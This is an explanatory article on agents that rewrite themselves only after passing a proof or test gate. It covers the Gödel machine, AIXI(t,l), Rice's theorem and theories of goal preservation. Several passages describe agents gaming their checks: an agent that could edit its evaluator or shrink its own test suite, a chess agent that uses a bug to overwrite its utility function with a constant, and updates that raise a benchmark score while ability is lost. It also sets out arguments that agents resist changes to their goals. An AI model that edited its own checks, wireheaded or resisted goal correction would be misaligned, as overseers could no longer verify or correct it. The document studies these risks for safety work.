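# Self-modification permitted only after proof or testing, from the Gödel machine to benchmark-validated agents

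## What it means to gate an agent's changes to itself

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that can rewrite its own code and then run as the new version, whereas most programs change only when a person edits them. Some designs let the agent make any change it proposes. Others include a gate, which is a rule that decides whether a proposed change takes effect. Some gates require a mathematical proof that the change is worthwhile, and others require a good enough result on a set of tests. Gates matter to AI safety because a program that rewrites itself could lose the goal its designers gave it.

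Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) define self-modification formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. An ordinary agent uses a rule, called its policy, to pick each action based on its history of actions and observations. A self-modifying agent picks both an action in the world and the policy that will pick its next action. If it always chooses its present policy, it never modifies itself. A program that learns under one unchanging learning rule therefore does not count as self-modifying, even though its behaviour changes as it learns. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a different definition in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They treat a present-day agent as a language model plus a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model), and they count any lasting change the agent causes in either, including further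 training. Working notes that the agent discards at the end of a task do not count.

### One change, from proposal to switch

Suppose an agent answers questions by looking up names in an alphabetical list of a million entries. Its search routine reads from the top, so if every name is equally likely to come up, it reads about half a million entries per question on average. The agent now writes a replacement that uses binary search. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats, reading at most twenty entries per question.

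Write p for the current program and p′ for the program with the new routine. The part of the agent that wrote p′ is the proposer, and p′ is the candidate. The agent also has a utility function U, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome and so states what the agent is to maximize. Here U might give one point for every right answer and subtract a little for computing time. The gate takes the two programs and returns one of two answers:

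G(p, p′) = accept or reject.

The criterion is the statement about p′ that someone or something has to prove or support before the gate accepts. The obvious choice is that switching to p′ gives higher expected U than staying with p. A narrower one is that, on any alphabetical list without duplicates, the new routine returns the same entry as the old one and inspects no more than twenty entries. The narrower statement can be true even when the switch lowers U. If nearly every question concerns the first name on the list, for example, the old routine finds it at once and the new one needs almost twenty steps. Inferring the first statement from the second therefore requires an assumption about which questions the agent will get.

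The evaluator examines the evidence. In a proof gate, it checks a formal proof of the criterion. In a test gate, it runs p and p′ on a sample of questions and compares the scores. If it accepts the change, a switch replaces p with p′. Designers often keep the switch outside the proposer's control. For example, in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes a new rule for its own behaviour, and the runtime around it controls whether the rule persists.

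A gating scheme also specifies which parts of the system cannot be edited from inside the loop. If the component that proposes changes could edit the evaluator, it could get any change approved by editing the evaluator first. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) therefore has people write the acceptance tests before the change exists and keeps those tests out of the improving system's reach. By contrast, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) lets the system rewrite all its software, including the search for proofs, and keeps only some parts reserved by the hardware fixed, such as the clock.

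### What a proof is, and what can go wrong with one

A proof gate needs a formal system, which consists of a precise language, axioms (statements accepted without proof), and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. For the search routine, the axioms would describe what each machine instruction does, give the code of the two routines, and state that the list being searched is in order.

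A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Consistency is the weaker property, but a proof-based gate still needs it. In an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, so a gate built on one could accept any candidate, and the proof would be formally correct.

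A consistent system can still be wrong about the machine it describes. For example, an axiom that the computer adds any two whole numbers correctly contradicts nothing, but it is false. A computer that stores signed integers in 32 bits has a largest integer of a little over two billion, and any sum above that comes out wrong. Binary search usually finds the middle of a range by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the result. That sum can overflow on large arrays, as *a survey of binary search* notes. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this error was present in a binary search that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested. The proof held for ideal integers, which have no upper limit, but not for the integers the computer used.

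Checking a proof is easier than finding one. A short program can confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and it always finishes. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing the two tasks: a formal system of arithmetic has a mechanical test for whether a text is a proof, but usually none for whether a statement has a proof. A program could generate every possible text in order of length and check each one, and it would eventually reach any proof that exists. But an alphabet of fifty symbols yields about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of a hundred symbols, and the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If there is no proof, the search may never stop.

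A proof gate may be unable to accept a change that is a real improvement, because the claim that it is an improvement can be true but unprovable in the gate's formal system. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem establishes that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute, and some of these are true. Adding axioms can settle a particular case, but the larger system will also have true statements it cannot prove.

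### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that no gate can work out for every candidate, without being given a proof, whether it is an improvement. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure that always finishes can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

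*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to gates. Let a program score 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise, and let p be a program that outputs 0. A candidate replacement, p′, runs the gate on the pair (p, p′), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. (A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) If the gate accepts p′, then p′ scores 0 and is no improvement on p, and if the gate rejects p′, then p′ scores 1 and would have been an improvement. Every fully automatic gate that always returns an answer therefore makes one of these two mistakes on some candidate. Adding random choices to the gate does not help if its error rate must still be bounded. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

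One can still prove things about a particular program, such as that a given binary search works on a given machine, because Rice's theorem only rules out a single method for all programs. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine. If making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the time without calculating how much utility it brings.

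Moser and colleagues show that a gate which accepts only candidates proved to be improvements in a fixed sound system never accepts a non-improvement, but misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list all the provable improvements by working through every possible proof, but no program can list exactly the true ones, because confirming that p scores 0 may require confirming that it runs forever.

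A time limit avoids Rice's theorem by replacing the original question with one that can be answered by running the program. Running p′ for a million steps shows whether it outputs 1 within that time. The answer is exact, but it covers only the time-limited score, not what p′ does afterwards.

### From proof to testing

Testing is an older idea than proof. By Ren and colleagues' account, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO was already rewriting its own problem-solving rules in the early 1980s, though it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove the bad ones. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group used a method that undid self-modifications unless faster reward had followed them. The Gödel machine of 2003 required proof instead of a track record. When language models made it practical for agents to edit their own code, researchers returned to testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025)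 argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to such an agent will help. For example, whether an extra tool is useful depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained. They instead score new versions on programming benchmarks, explicitly assuming that a higher score indicates better coding ability and, with it, a better ability to self-modify.

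### Performance, objective and later versions

If p′ passes its gate, one might want to conclude that it performs better than p, that it pursues the same objective as p, or that all versions descended from it will do so too. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

With the search routine, it is easy to check both that performance improves and that the objective stays the same. The new routine returns the same entries sooner and the rest of the program is unchanged, so p′ has the same objective as p. Everitt and colleagues mention such speed-ups as self-modifications that may be worth having. They also describe a case where measured performance rises but the objective changes. An agent plays chess through a text interface, with a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent now scores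 perfectly under the new function, which does not favour playing chess over anything else.

An agent's behaviour does not determine its objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that for any policy, one can write down a utility function that the policy maximizes, by assigning full utility to each action the policy would take and none to any other. A program that wins every test game may be aiming to win, or it may equally have some other aim that leads to the same moves in those games. To support the claim about the objective, a gate needs either evidence about how the program works internally or an argument that the change left the relevant part alone.

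Another difficulty is that p′ may contain a different gate for later versions. While installing binary search, for example, the agent might also cut its test suite from a thousand questions to ten to save time. Every answer p′ gives may still be right, but the next candidate would face a much weaker check.

An agent can lose abilities over a series of accepted updates even when the gate never changes. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs and a benchmark with a time limit on each task. With ten tasks, the starting program can solve all of them, but too slowly to score on any. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. The score rises by one each time, so the gate accepts the update. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve with unlimited time has fallen from 10 to 5.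 The example involves no adversary or self-referential program. Each verdict was correct about the time-limited score, and a longer time limit would have exposed the loss.

Any guarantee from a gate therefore has a stated claim, a set of assumptions and a period for which it holds. For the binary search, the claim is that the routine finds the right entry. This assumes that the list is sorted and that the sums fit into the computer's integers, and the guarantee lasts as long as the code and hardware stay the same. Liu and Long (2026) make a similar point in *Masked Erosion* about safety rules in an agent's scaffold. A scaffold that is safe with one language model may not stay safe when the operator swaps the model.

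Gates differ in how far ahead their guarantees extend, and many cover only a single change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate for an endless series of edits. Each edit may use only a shrinking share of a fixed error allowance, so the chance of ever accepting a false improvement stays bounded however many edits follow. Schmidhuber goes further than either and claims that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it affects. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes it harder to say how much an agent can prove about versions of itself that reason from the same axioms.

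## How the Gödel machine decides whether to rewrite itself

The Gödel machine searches for proofs about itself while it does its ordinary work.

The machine has a single life of steps 1 to T, where T may be unknown. At each step the hardware performs one elementary operation on the machine's state s, a string of bits that includes everything in its memory. One part of s, called time, holds the number of the current step. Other parts hold the latest input from the environment (x), the latest output (y) and the software (p). The initial software, p(1), consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the processor. The problem solver interacts with the environment. It can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one, since the machine may replace it later.

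Rewards arrive as part of the input. In the paper's main example, the utility of a state is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the average under μ, the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. The machine may have no information about μ except that it belongs to a set M of possible distributions. Because the machine's lifetime is limited, steps used for proofs or rewrites leave fewer for earning reward, which u takes into account. A designer could instead define u as the worst-case reward or the reward per step, as long as a formula can express it.

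### The axioms

The initial software contains a list of axioms, which fall into six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the state. For example, on a certain 64-bit machine, the number that marks the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless there is a jump or an overflow.
- Reward axioms give the cost of instructions and outputs and the value of inputs. One example adds 3 to the total reward whenever a particular pair of input bits is 11.
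- Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on earlier outputs. They may allow any computable distribution, or they may describe an environment that is predictable in every detail.
- Uncertainty and string axioms are the standard ones for arithmetic, calculus, probability and the handling of bit strings. With them the machine can derive bounds on its expected reward or remaining lifetime.
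- Initial state axioms list the contents of memory at step 1, including the code of p(1).
- Utility axioms define u.

The software therefore contains a full description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this is not circular, since a program can print its own code.

### Writing a proof

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which write the proofs. A technique can read any part of the state but can write freely only in a scratch area. It builds its proof with six special instructions.

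The instruction get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the proof, and apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference to lines m and n and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the machine stops the technique. The instruction delete-theorem(m) removes line m to save memory. Because a technique cannot add an invalid line, the machine does not need to recheck the finished proof.

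A fourth instruction, state2theorem(m, n), reads bits m to n of the current state and adds a theorem giving their values at a certain time. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls it at step 7,770,000 and obtains a theorem about bits 6 to 9 at step 7,775,555, because the reading took the steps in between. The instruction does nothing if reading the bits might change them. It lets the machine use what it has learned from its inputs. The machine can also run a program and record the output, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the program does.

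The last two instructions concern the rewrite itself. A technique uses the fifth, set-switchprog(m, n), to copy part of its scratch area into a place called switchprog. The program stored there would carry out the rewrite, and the resulting software is the candidate. The sixth, check(), determines whether the rewrite can go ahead.

### The target theorem and the switch

When a technique calls check(), the machine looks at the last line of the proof. The line has to be a target theorem, which has this form:

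u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

Switchbit is a single bit that starts at 0, and t₁ is a step in the near future. The left side is the utility of running switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the utility of continuing with p, which will keep looking for other rewrites. The formula does not need a separate term for the candidate, because the state s(t₁) includes the contents of switchprog.

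The theorem concerns one particular time, t₁, so a proof can come too late. The machine checks whether it can still set switchbit before t₁. If it can, it sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog. Otherwise, check() ends and nothing happens. The initial software has no other way to set the bit or start switchprog.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine switches as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

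Switchprog can then rewrite any of the software, even check() itself. It might change only how the two parts of p share the processor, or it might replace the problem solver or add useful theorems to the axioms to shorten later proofs. It can even replace the utility function if the machine proves that the change is worthwhile according to the current one. In an environment where the best strategy is to repeat one simple action forever, it might delete the proof searcher to save time. It cannot change the clock or the input. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the machine cannot rewrite external rewards either, but that the text of the axioms is stored in ordinary memory, where only the need for a proof protects it.

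### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 states that if the formal system is consistent and a formula can express the utility function u, then any switch the machine makes because of a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal. The theorem addresses the worry that taking the first improvement it finds might leave the machine worse off than waiting for a better one.

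In the proof, the machine can either run the present switchprog at t₁ or keep searching. The value of continuing to search already includes every rewrite that the searcher would later find and carry out. If one of those rewrites made waiting the better choice, the right side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not then have proved the theorem if its formal system is consistent.

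The utility of switching includes the effects of any later rewrites that the new software would make, so a candidate that would go on to ruin itself has a low utility. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) relies on this to claim that one proof also covers the later rewrites.

A switch is "globally optimal" only in comparison with continuing to run the same searcher. A far better program may exist, but if the searcher would never find it, it adds nothing to the value of waiting. Two machines with the same goal and different searchers could therefore switch to different programs, and both switches would count as globally optimal. A poor searcher lowers the standard a new program must meet, because there is less to gain by continuing the search.

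### A worked example

Suppose a machine has 10⁹ steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per 1,000 steps on average. It has found a candidate program that would earn 1 unit per 500 steps, but installing it takes 10⁶ steps, during which the machine earns nothing. Suppose also that, according to the axioms, no program can earn more than 1 unit per 500 steps and no rewrite can take fewer than 10⁶ steps.

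If the machine never switches, it earns 10⁹ / 1,000 = 1,000,000 units. If it switches now, it earns

(10⁹ − 10⁶) / 500 = 1,998,000 units.

It could also wait d steps and then switch. It would earn d/1,000 units while waiting, and afterwards at most (10⁹ − 10⁶ − d)/500. The total is at most

1,998,000 − d/1,000 units.

The machine loses a thousandth of a unit for each step it delays, and rewriting itself several times would be worse still, because each rewrite takes another million steps. Switching now is better than every alternative, so the machine can prove the target theorem.

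The result depends on how much time is left. With exactly two million steps left, the machine would earn 2,000 units whether it switched or not, so the strict target theorem would be false and the relaxed one true. With less time, the machine would earn less by installing the candidate than by keeping its current code.

Without the two axioms about other programs, the machine can still prove that the candidate earns twice as much as its present software. But it can no longer prove the target theorem from this, because it has no upper limit on what it might gain by waiting. If the searcher would, 10,000 steps from now, find a program that earns 1 unit per 100 steps and also takes 10⁶ steps to install, the machine would earn about 9,990,000 units by waiting for it, five times what the present candidate would bring.

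If the candidate keeps the proof searcher, the machine could switch now and still find the better program later, but it would then have to install twice. Suppose the search stops during installation and the better program is d search steps away. Switching now gains d/1,000 units, because the machine earns at the higher rate while it searches. The extra installation takes a million steps, so at the final rate of 1 unit per 100 steps the machine forgoes 10,000 units. Switching now is therefore better only if d is greater than ten million. To prove the target theorem, the machine would need information about what its own searcher will find, and when. The two axioms made this unnecessary by limiting what any program could achieve.

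A commenter in the online discussion of *AI reflection problem* asked whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself. The commenter argued that because the value of waiting includes all later improvements, the first rewrite to pass will probably look like a jump straight to the best strategy. That can happen in simple cases, such as a machine with a lever that gives the maximum reward. But the commenter saw no clear reason why the search should end if the best strategy is uncomputable or nobody can prove that it is best.

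The machine could sometimes prove that a rewrite is better than waiting without proving that it is the best possible. One example is Schmidhuber's doubling of a subroutine's speed, if the subroutine belongs to the proof searcher and the change takes almost no time. The new searcher finds whatever the old one would have found, only sooner. The machine can therefore compare the two futures without knowing what either contains, though it must still prove that finding later rewrites sooner is no disadvantage. To do that, it has to reason about the value of its own future proofs, and Löb's theorem makes such reasoning difficult.

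A deadline can also give the machine grounds to rewrite itself. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should change its plans and set off now. After this small rewrite, it can still improve the details of its route and its plans for tomorrow.

### Consistent axioms can be false

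Theorem 4.1 assumes that the formal system is consistent, but its proof requires the system to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The proof goes from "the system proves that switching is better" to "switching is better", while consistency guarantees only that the system does not also prove the opposite. Consistency would be enough if the system could refute every false target theorem, since a proof of a false one would then produce a contradiction. A system with false axioms about the environment may be unable to do this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also infers from consistency that the comparison is true. Moser and colleagues assume soundness for their proof gate.

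Suppose the environment axioms in the worked example are wrong, and the real environment gives no reward for the candidate's outputs. The axioms are still consistent, because an environment could give the rewards they describe. The machine correctly derives from them a gain of 998,000 units over never switching. It installs the candidate and receives no reward for the rest of its life, when it could have received a million units by keeping its existing software. If the candidate has no proof searcher, the machine also loses its means of making another change.

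If the machine keeps its searcher, the missing rewards can cause a different problem. Suppose an axiom guarantees a certain input at a certain step, but a different input arrives. A proof technique can use state2theorem to add the observation to its proof, where it contradicts the axiom. The system is now inconsistent, so it can prove a target theorem for any program in switchprog, and the proof requirement no longer screens out bad rewrites.

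Schmidhuber's remedy is to use probabilities. If the axioms give an input a probability of 0.99, a different input is unlikely but doesn't necessarily contradict them. He suggests treating the hardware probabilistically too, because real hardware makes errors. No theorem about the machine is then completely certain. The probabilities can also be wrong. If the axioms give the candidate a 99% chance of doubling the machine's reward when the true chance is 1%, the machine will still prove that it should switch.

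### How the proof searcher divides its time

The searcher has no advance information about which proof technique will succeed or how long it will take, so it uses a version of Leonid Levin's universal search. Each technique w starts with a probability P(w), and techniques with higher probability get more time. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique with l instructions can have probability K⁻ˡ, which favors shorter techniques.

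The search runs in phases. In phase i, the searcher tries every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, running each for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps and clearing the scratch area before trying the next. A technique with probability 1/8 gets its first step in phase 3, two steps in phase 4 and 128 steps in phase 10. Because the probabilities add up to no more than 1, phase i takes at most about 2ⁱ steps, not counting the time spent clearing the scratch area.

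Searching through proof techniques can be much faster than going through all possible proofs in order of length. A proof with a million lines may come from a technique that repeats one operation in a loop, and the searcher will reach the proof early because the technique is short.

Schmidhuber's Theorem 5.1 bounds how long the proof search takes. If some technique w can prove statements of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the searcher needs at most O(f(k)) steps. The constant factor omitted by this notation is roughly 1/P(w) and does not grow with k.

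The search time can still be enormous. Suppose the language has 16 instructions and the shortest useful technique is 20 instructions long. Its probability is 16⁻²⁰, or 2⁻⁸⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it first gets enough time in phase 90. The earlier phases can take 2⁹⁰ steps, about 10²⁷, which would keep a computer running a billion steps per second busy for almost 40 billion years. The machine in the worked example had only 10⁹ steps left, so it would not get past phase 28 if the techniques used all their allotted time. By then, a technique with seven instructions would have run for a single step.

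A Gödel machine can reduce this constant by rewriting its own searcher, and Schmidhuber argues that the initial inefficiency need not matter after that. But the machine has to find the first proof with its original searcher. Designers can help by giving likely techniques a higher probability, or by adding useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems to add.

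If the first successful rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can store the technique that worked and spend half its time on new techniques that begin with it. It spends the other half on fresh attempts, so a misleading early success does not slow it down much.

### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Schmidhuber acknowledges two limits. First, because of incompleteness, no system that requires proof can accept every real improvement, and one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. Second, a machine with limited time and memory must ignore improvements whose proofs it cannot find or store.

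He replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". Researchers usually find out whether a program can be provably improved by working on it, and a Gödel machine could do that work itself.

This reply is fair about what people can prove, but people also adopt many improvements without a proof. A programmer may install a faster routine because it worked well in a trial, and go back to the old one if the new one fails. Schmidhuber's own method from the 1990s, the success-story algorithm, worked similarly. The Gödel machine can also run a trial, but the result can justify a rewrite only if the axioms allow the machine to derive a target theorem from it.

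In the discussion of *AI reflection problem*, one participant argued that a Gödel machine could not justify using RSA, a common encryption method, without a proof that it is unbreakable, although people use RSA without one. This slightly overstates the requirement, because the machine needs only to prove that using RSA has higher expected utility, and it might do so from an axiom about how often attackers succeed. But the participant also identified the underlying difficulty. The machine averages over possible states of the environment but not over possible answers to an unsolved mathematical problem. It can assign a 30% probability to rain, but it has no comparable way to assign a 95% probability to a conjecture on which a faster algorithm depends.

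### AIXI(t,l), a design with a fixed prover

The closest earlier design is Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), which also relies on proofs but never changes the part that checks them. It is a time-limited version of AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs all computable environments and could not run on any real computer.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI(t,l) writes out every bit string of a chosen length before it acts, and tests whether each one is a valid proof about some program. Each program produces an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and the proof must establish that the program never overestimates. AIXI(t,l) keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits. In every cycle after that, it runs each of them for up to t steps and carries out the action of the one with the highest estimate.

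The resulting agent's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the same limits on length, time and proof. But no computer could complete even the set-up, which for proofs of 1,000 bits means testing about 10³⁰¹ strings. Each cycle after that can take up to 2ˡ times as long as running one program. An earlier account, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes the proofs as the product of "blind extensive search".

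Both designs can miss a good program because no short enough proof about it is available. AIXI(t,l) needs a proof that a program's estimates are valid, and a fixed rule then picks the highest estimate. It never has to prove anything about its own later decisions, but it can never make its proof search faster. The Gödel machine needs a proof that compares two futures of its whole system, including its own search. This is harder to prove, but it allows the machine to improve any part of its software.

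A Gödel machine could start with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. With simple enough axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon AIXI(t,l)'s long set-up and start pressing. The machine would still have to find that proof with its initial searcher.

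## What a proof of higher utility says about goals

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to its current one. Schmidhuber uses this rule to answer the worry that the machine might adopt a "bogus" utility function that promises large rewards in the near future. Adopting one would not increase reward as measured by the current function, so the theorem the machine must prove would be false.

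Other replacements can pass. Suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward each time it presses a lever, and its axioms imply a 99.9% chance that the lever will keep giving reward for as long as the machine runs. Its utility function adds up the expected reward over all possible futures, which takes a long time to compute. A simpler function that counts lever presses leads to the same actions and leaves more time for pressing. If the extra presses add more expected reward than the small risk takes away, the machine can prove that it should install the simpler function and delete the old one. If the lever later stops rewarding it, the new version will keep pressing, even though the old function would have favoured looking for reward elsewhere.

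The proof searcher has no special protection either, and if the machine deletes it to save time, later changes no longer need a proof. The proof requirement therefore protects the expected total utility, as calculated by the old formula. It protects the formula and itself only where keeping them raises that total.

The machine uses its current utility function to judge whether to replace that function. After a replacement, it uses the new one to judge all later rewrites.

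### The argument that agents preserve their goals

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because changing a goal is usually a bad way to achieve it. A system that can change its own software uses its present utility function to compare the futures that would follow from each change. A version with a different function would work towards something else, so the future it produced would usually score lower.

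*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the argument to an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If something prompted this AI to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would compare the two by its present standard, which is how many paperclips each would lead to. The goal it already has would normally lead to more.

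There are exceptions. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro described three:

- A utility function can refer to itself. If it counts the time during which the agent's stored utility function has the value zero, the agent does best by overwriting the stored function.
- A utility function can take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it does not expect to need.
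- An agent in a conflict can add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and show the change to its opponent as a deterrent.

Omohundro considered the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting. The paper on the paperclip maker describes another case, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to change its goal. Giving in could then lead to more paperclips than refusing.

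In an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, an agent has two buttons, and its only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes its goal back. To keep its original goal throughout, the agent would have to avoid the left button. If it lets its goal change, it will alternate between the buttons and press the left one half the time.

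Gallow still finds some support for Omohundro's conclusion. If an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and it acts rationally on them, its choices are biased towards preserving those desires. Such choices are more likely than chance, but not necessarily probable.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects the argument on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. Before the change it does what the goal requires, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic considered Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal and knows that her decision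 will leave the wall unfinished.

This dispute affects what one can predict about rational agents in general, but a Gödel machine's designer has already settled it for that machine. The target theorem applies the present utility formula to the rest of the machine's life, including the part after a change of goal. Whether giving up a goal is irrational in some broader sense therefore doesn't affect which self-modifications the machine permits.

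### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In Everitt and colleagues' model of utility modification, the agent picks both an action at step t and the utility function uₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ).

The agent chooses the action with the highest value, and the result depends on how the designer defines value. If hₖ is the history up to step k, the three definitions are:

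hedonistic: E_now [ uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

ignorant: E_now [ uₜ(hₜ) + γ uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

realistic: E_new [ uₜ(hₜ) + γ uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

E_now is the average if the agent follows its present policy for all later actions, and E_new is the average if it follows the policies it actually installs. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent accounts for the effect of modifications on its later behaviour.

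Consider again the chess program that can exploit a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that the program earns 0.6 per step on average while it tries to win, and that it would earn only 0.1 per step once it stopped trying. The three definitions then give these values:

| Agent | Keep the chess function | Install "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
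| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the chess function |

Keeping the function is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in every case. The hedonistic agent counts a full point for each step after the change, which adds up to 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as well as before. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current step and 0.1 from each later one, which gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

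Everitt and colleagues prove that installing the constant function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, not only in this example. Afterwards, what happens in the game may no longer affect the agent's choices, or the agent may act only to survive so that it can keep registering utility. An ignorant agent has no reason to seek out a harmful modification or to avoid one, so it may damage itself by accident.

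For realistic agents, their Theorem 16 gives a guarantee. Let π₁ be the agent's initial policy and πₜ the policy it has at step t, and let Q₁ be the realistic value of an action according to the first utility function, u₁. If π₁ is optimal, then for every history h that the agent can reach by its own actions,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Each later policy chooses actions that are as good by the original utility function as those the initial policy would have chosen. If a new policy would act worse after some observation, installing it would lower the expected total utility, because the model gives every observation a probability above zero. An optimal agent therefore won't install it. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

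Under the theorem, the agent may replace its utility function with a different one if the resulting behaviour scores equally well by u₁. The theorem also doesn't cover situations that the agent's actions never lead to, and a later policy might act badly in them.

It also requires that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the next observation depend on past modifications. This rules out most of the exceptions above. Omohundro's self-referring function depends directly on what the agent has stored. When an opponent or captor reacts to the agent's utility function, later observations depend on the modification. In Gallow's example, a single button press both acts on the world and changes the agent's goal, whereas the model lets the agent choose the two separately. The model also doesn't account for memory use, so an agent in it gains nothing by shortening its utility function.

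Like the realistic definition, the Gödel machine's target theorem uses the present utility function and accounts for the software that will run after the switch. But the machine does not meet the main condition of Theorem 16, that the agent acts optimally from the beginning, because it may start with a poor problem solver.

### When the agent is only nearly optimal

Perfect optimality matters more to the guarantee than one might expect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available value by a small amount ε. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards, measured at step t, can be as large as

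min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent's first choice may lose up to ε of utility, so it may install a policy that will lose δ = ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. This loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the maximum total utility.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent can earn at most 100. Its possible loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps, about 1.5 after 500, and the full 100 after about 920. An agent with a fixed policy that stays within ε of the best in every situation would never lose more than 0.01.

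These figures are averages over what the agent might observe, and a single course of events can go wrong much sooner. In a variant of an example by Tětek and colleagues, the agent installs a policy that works well unless one rare observation occurs, after which the agent earns nothing for the rest of its life. If the observation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is less than 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error, but the agent loses 99 of the 100 units if the observation occurs.

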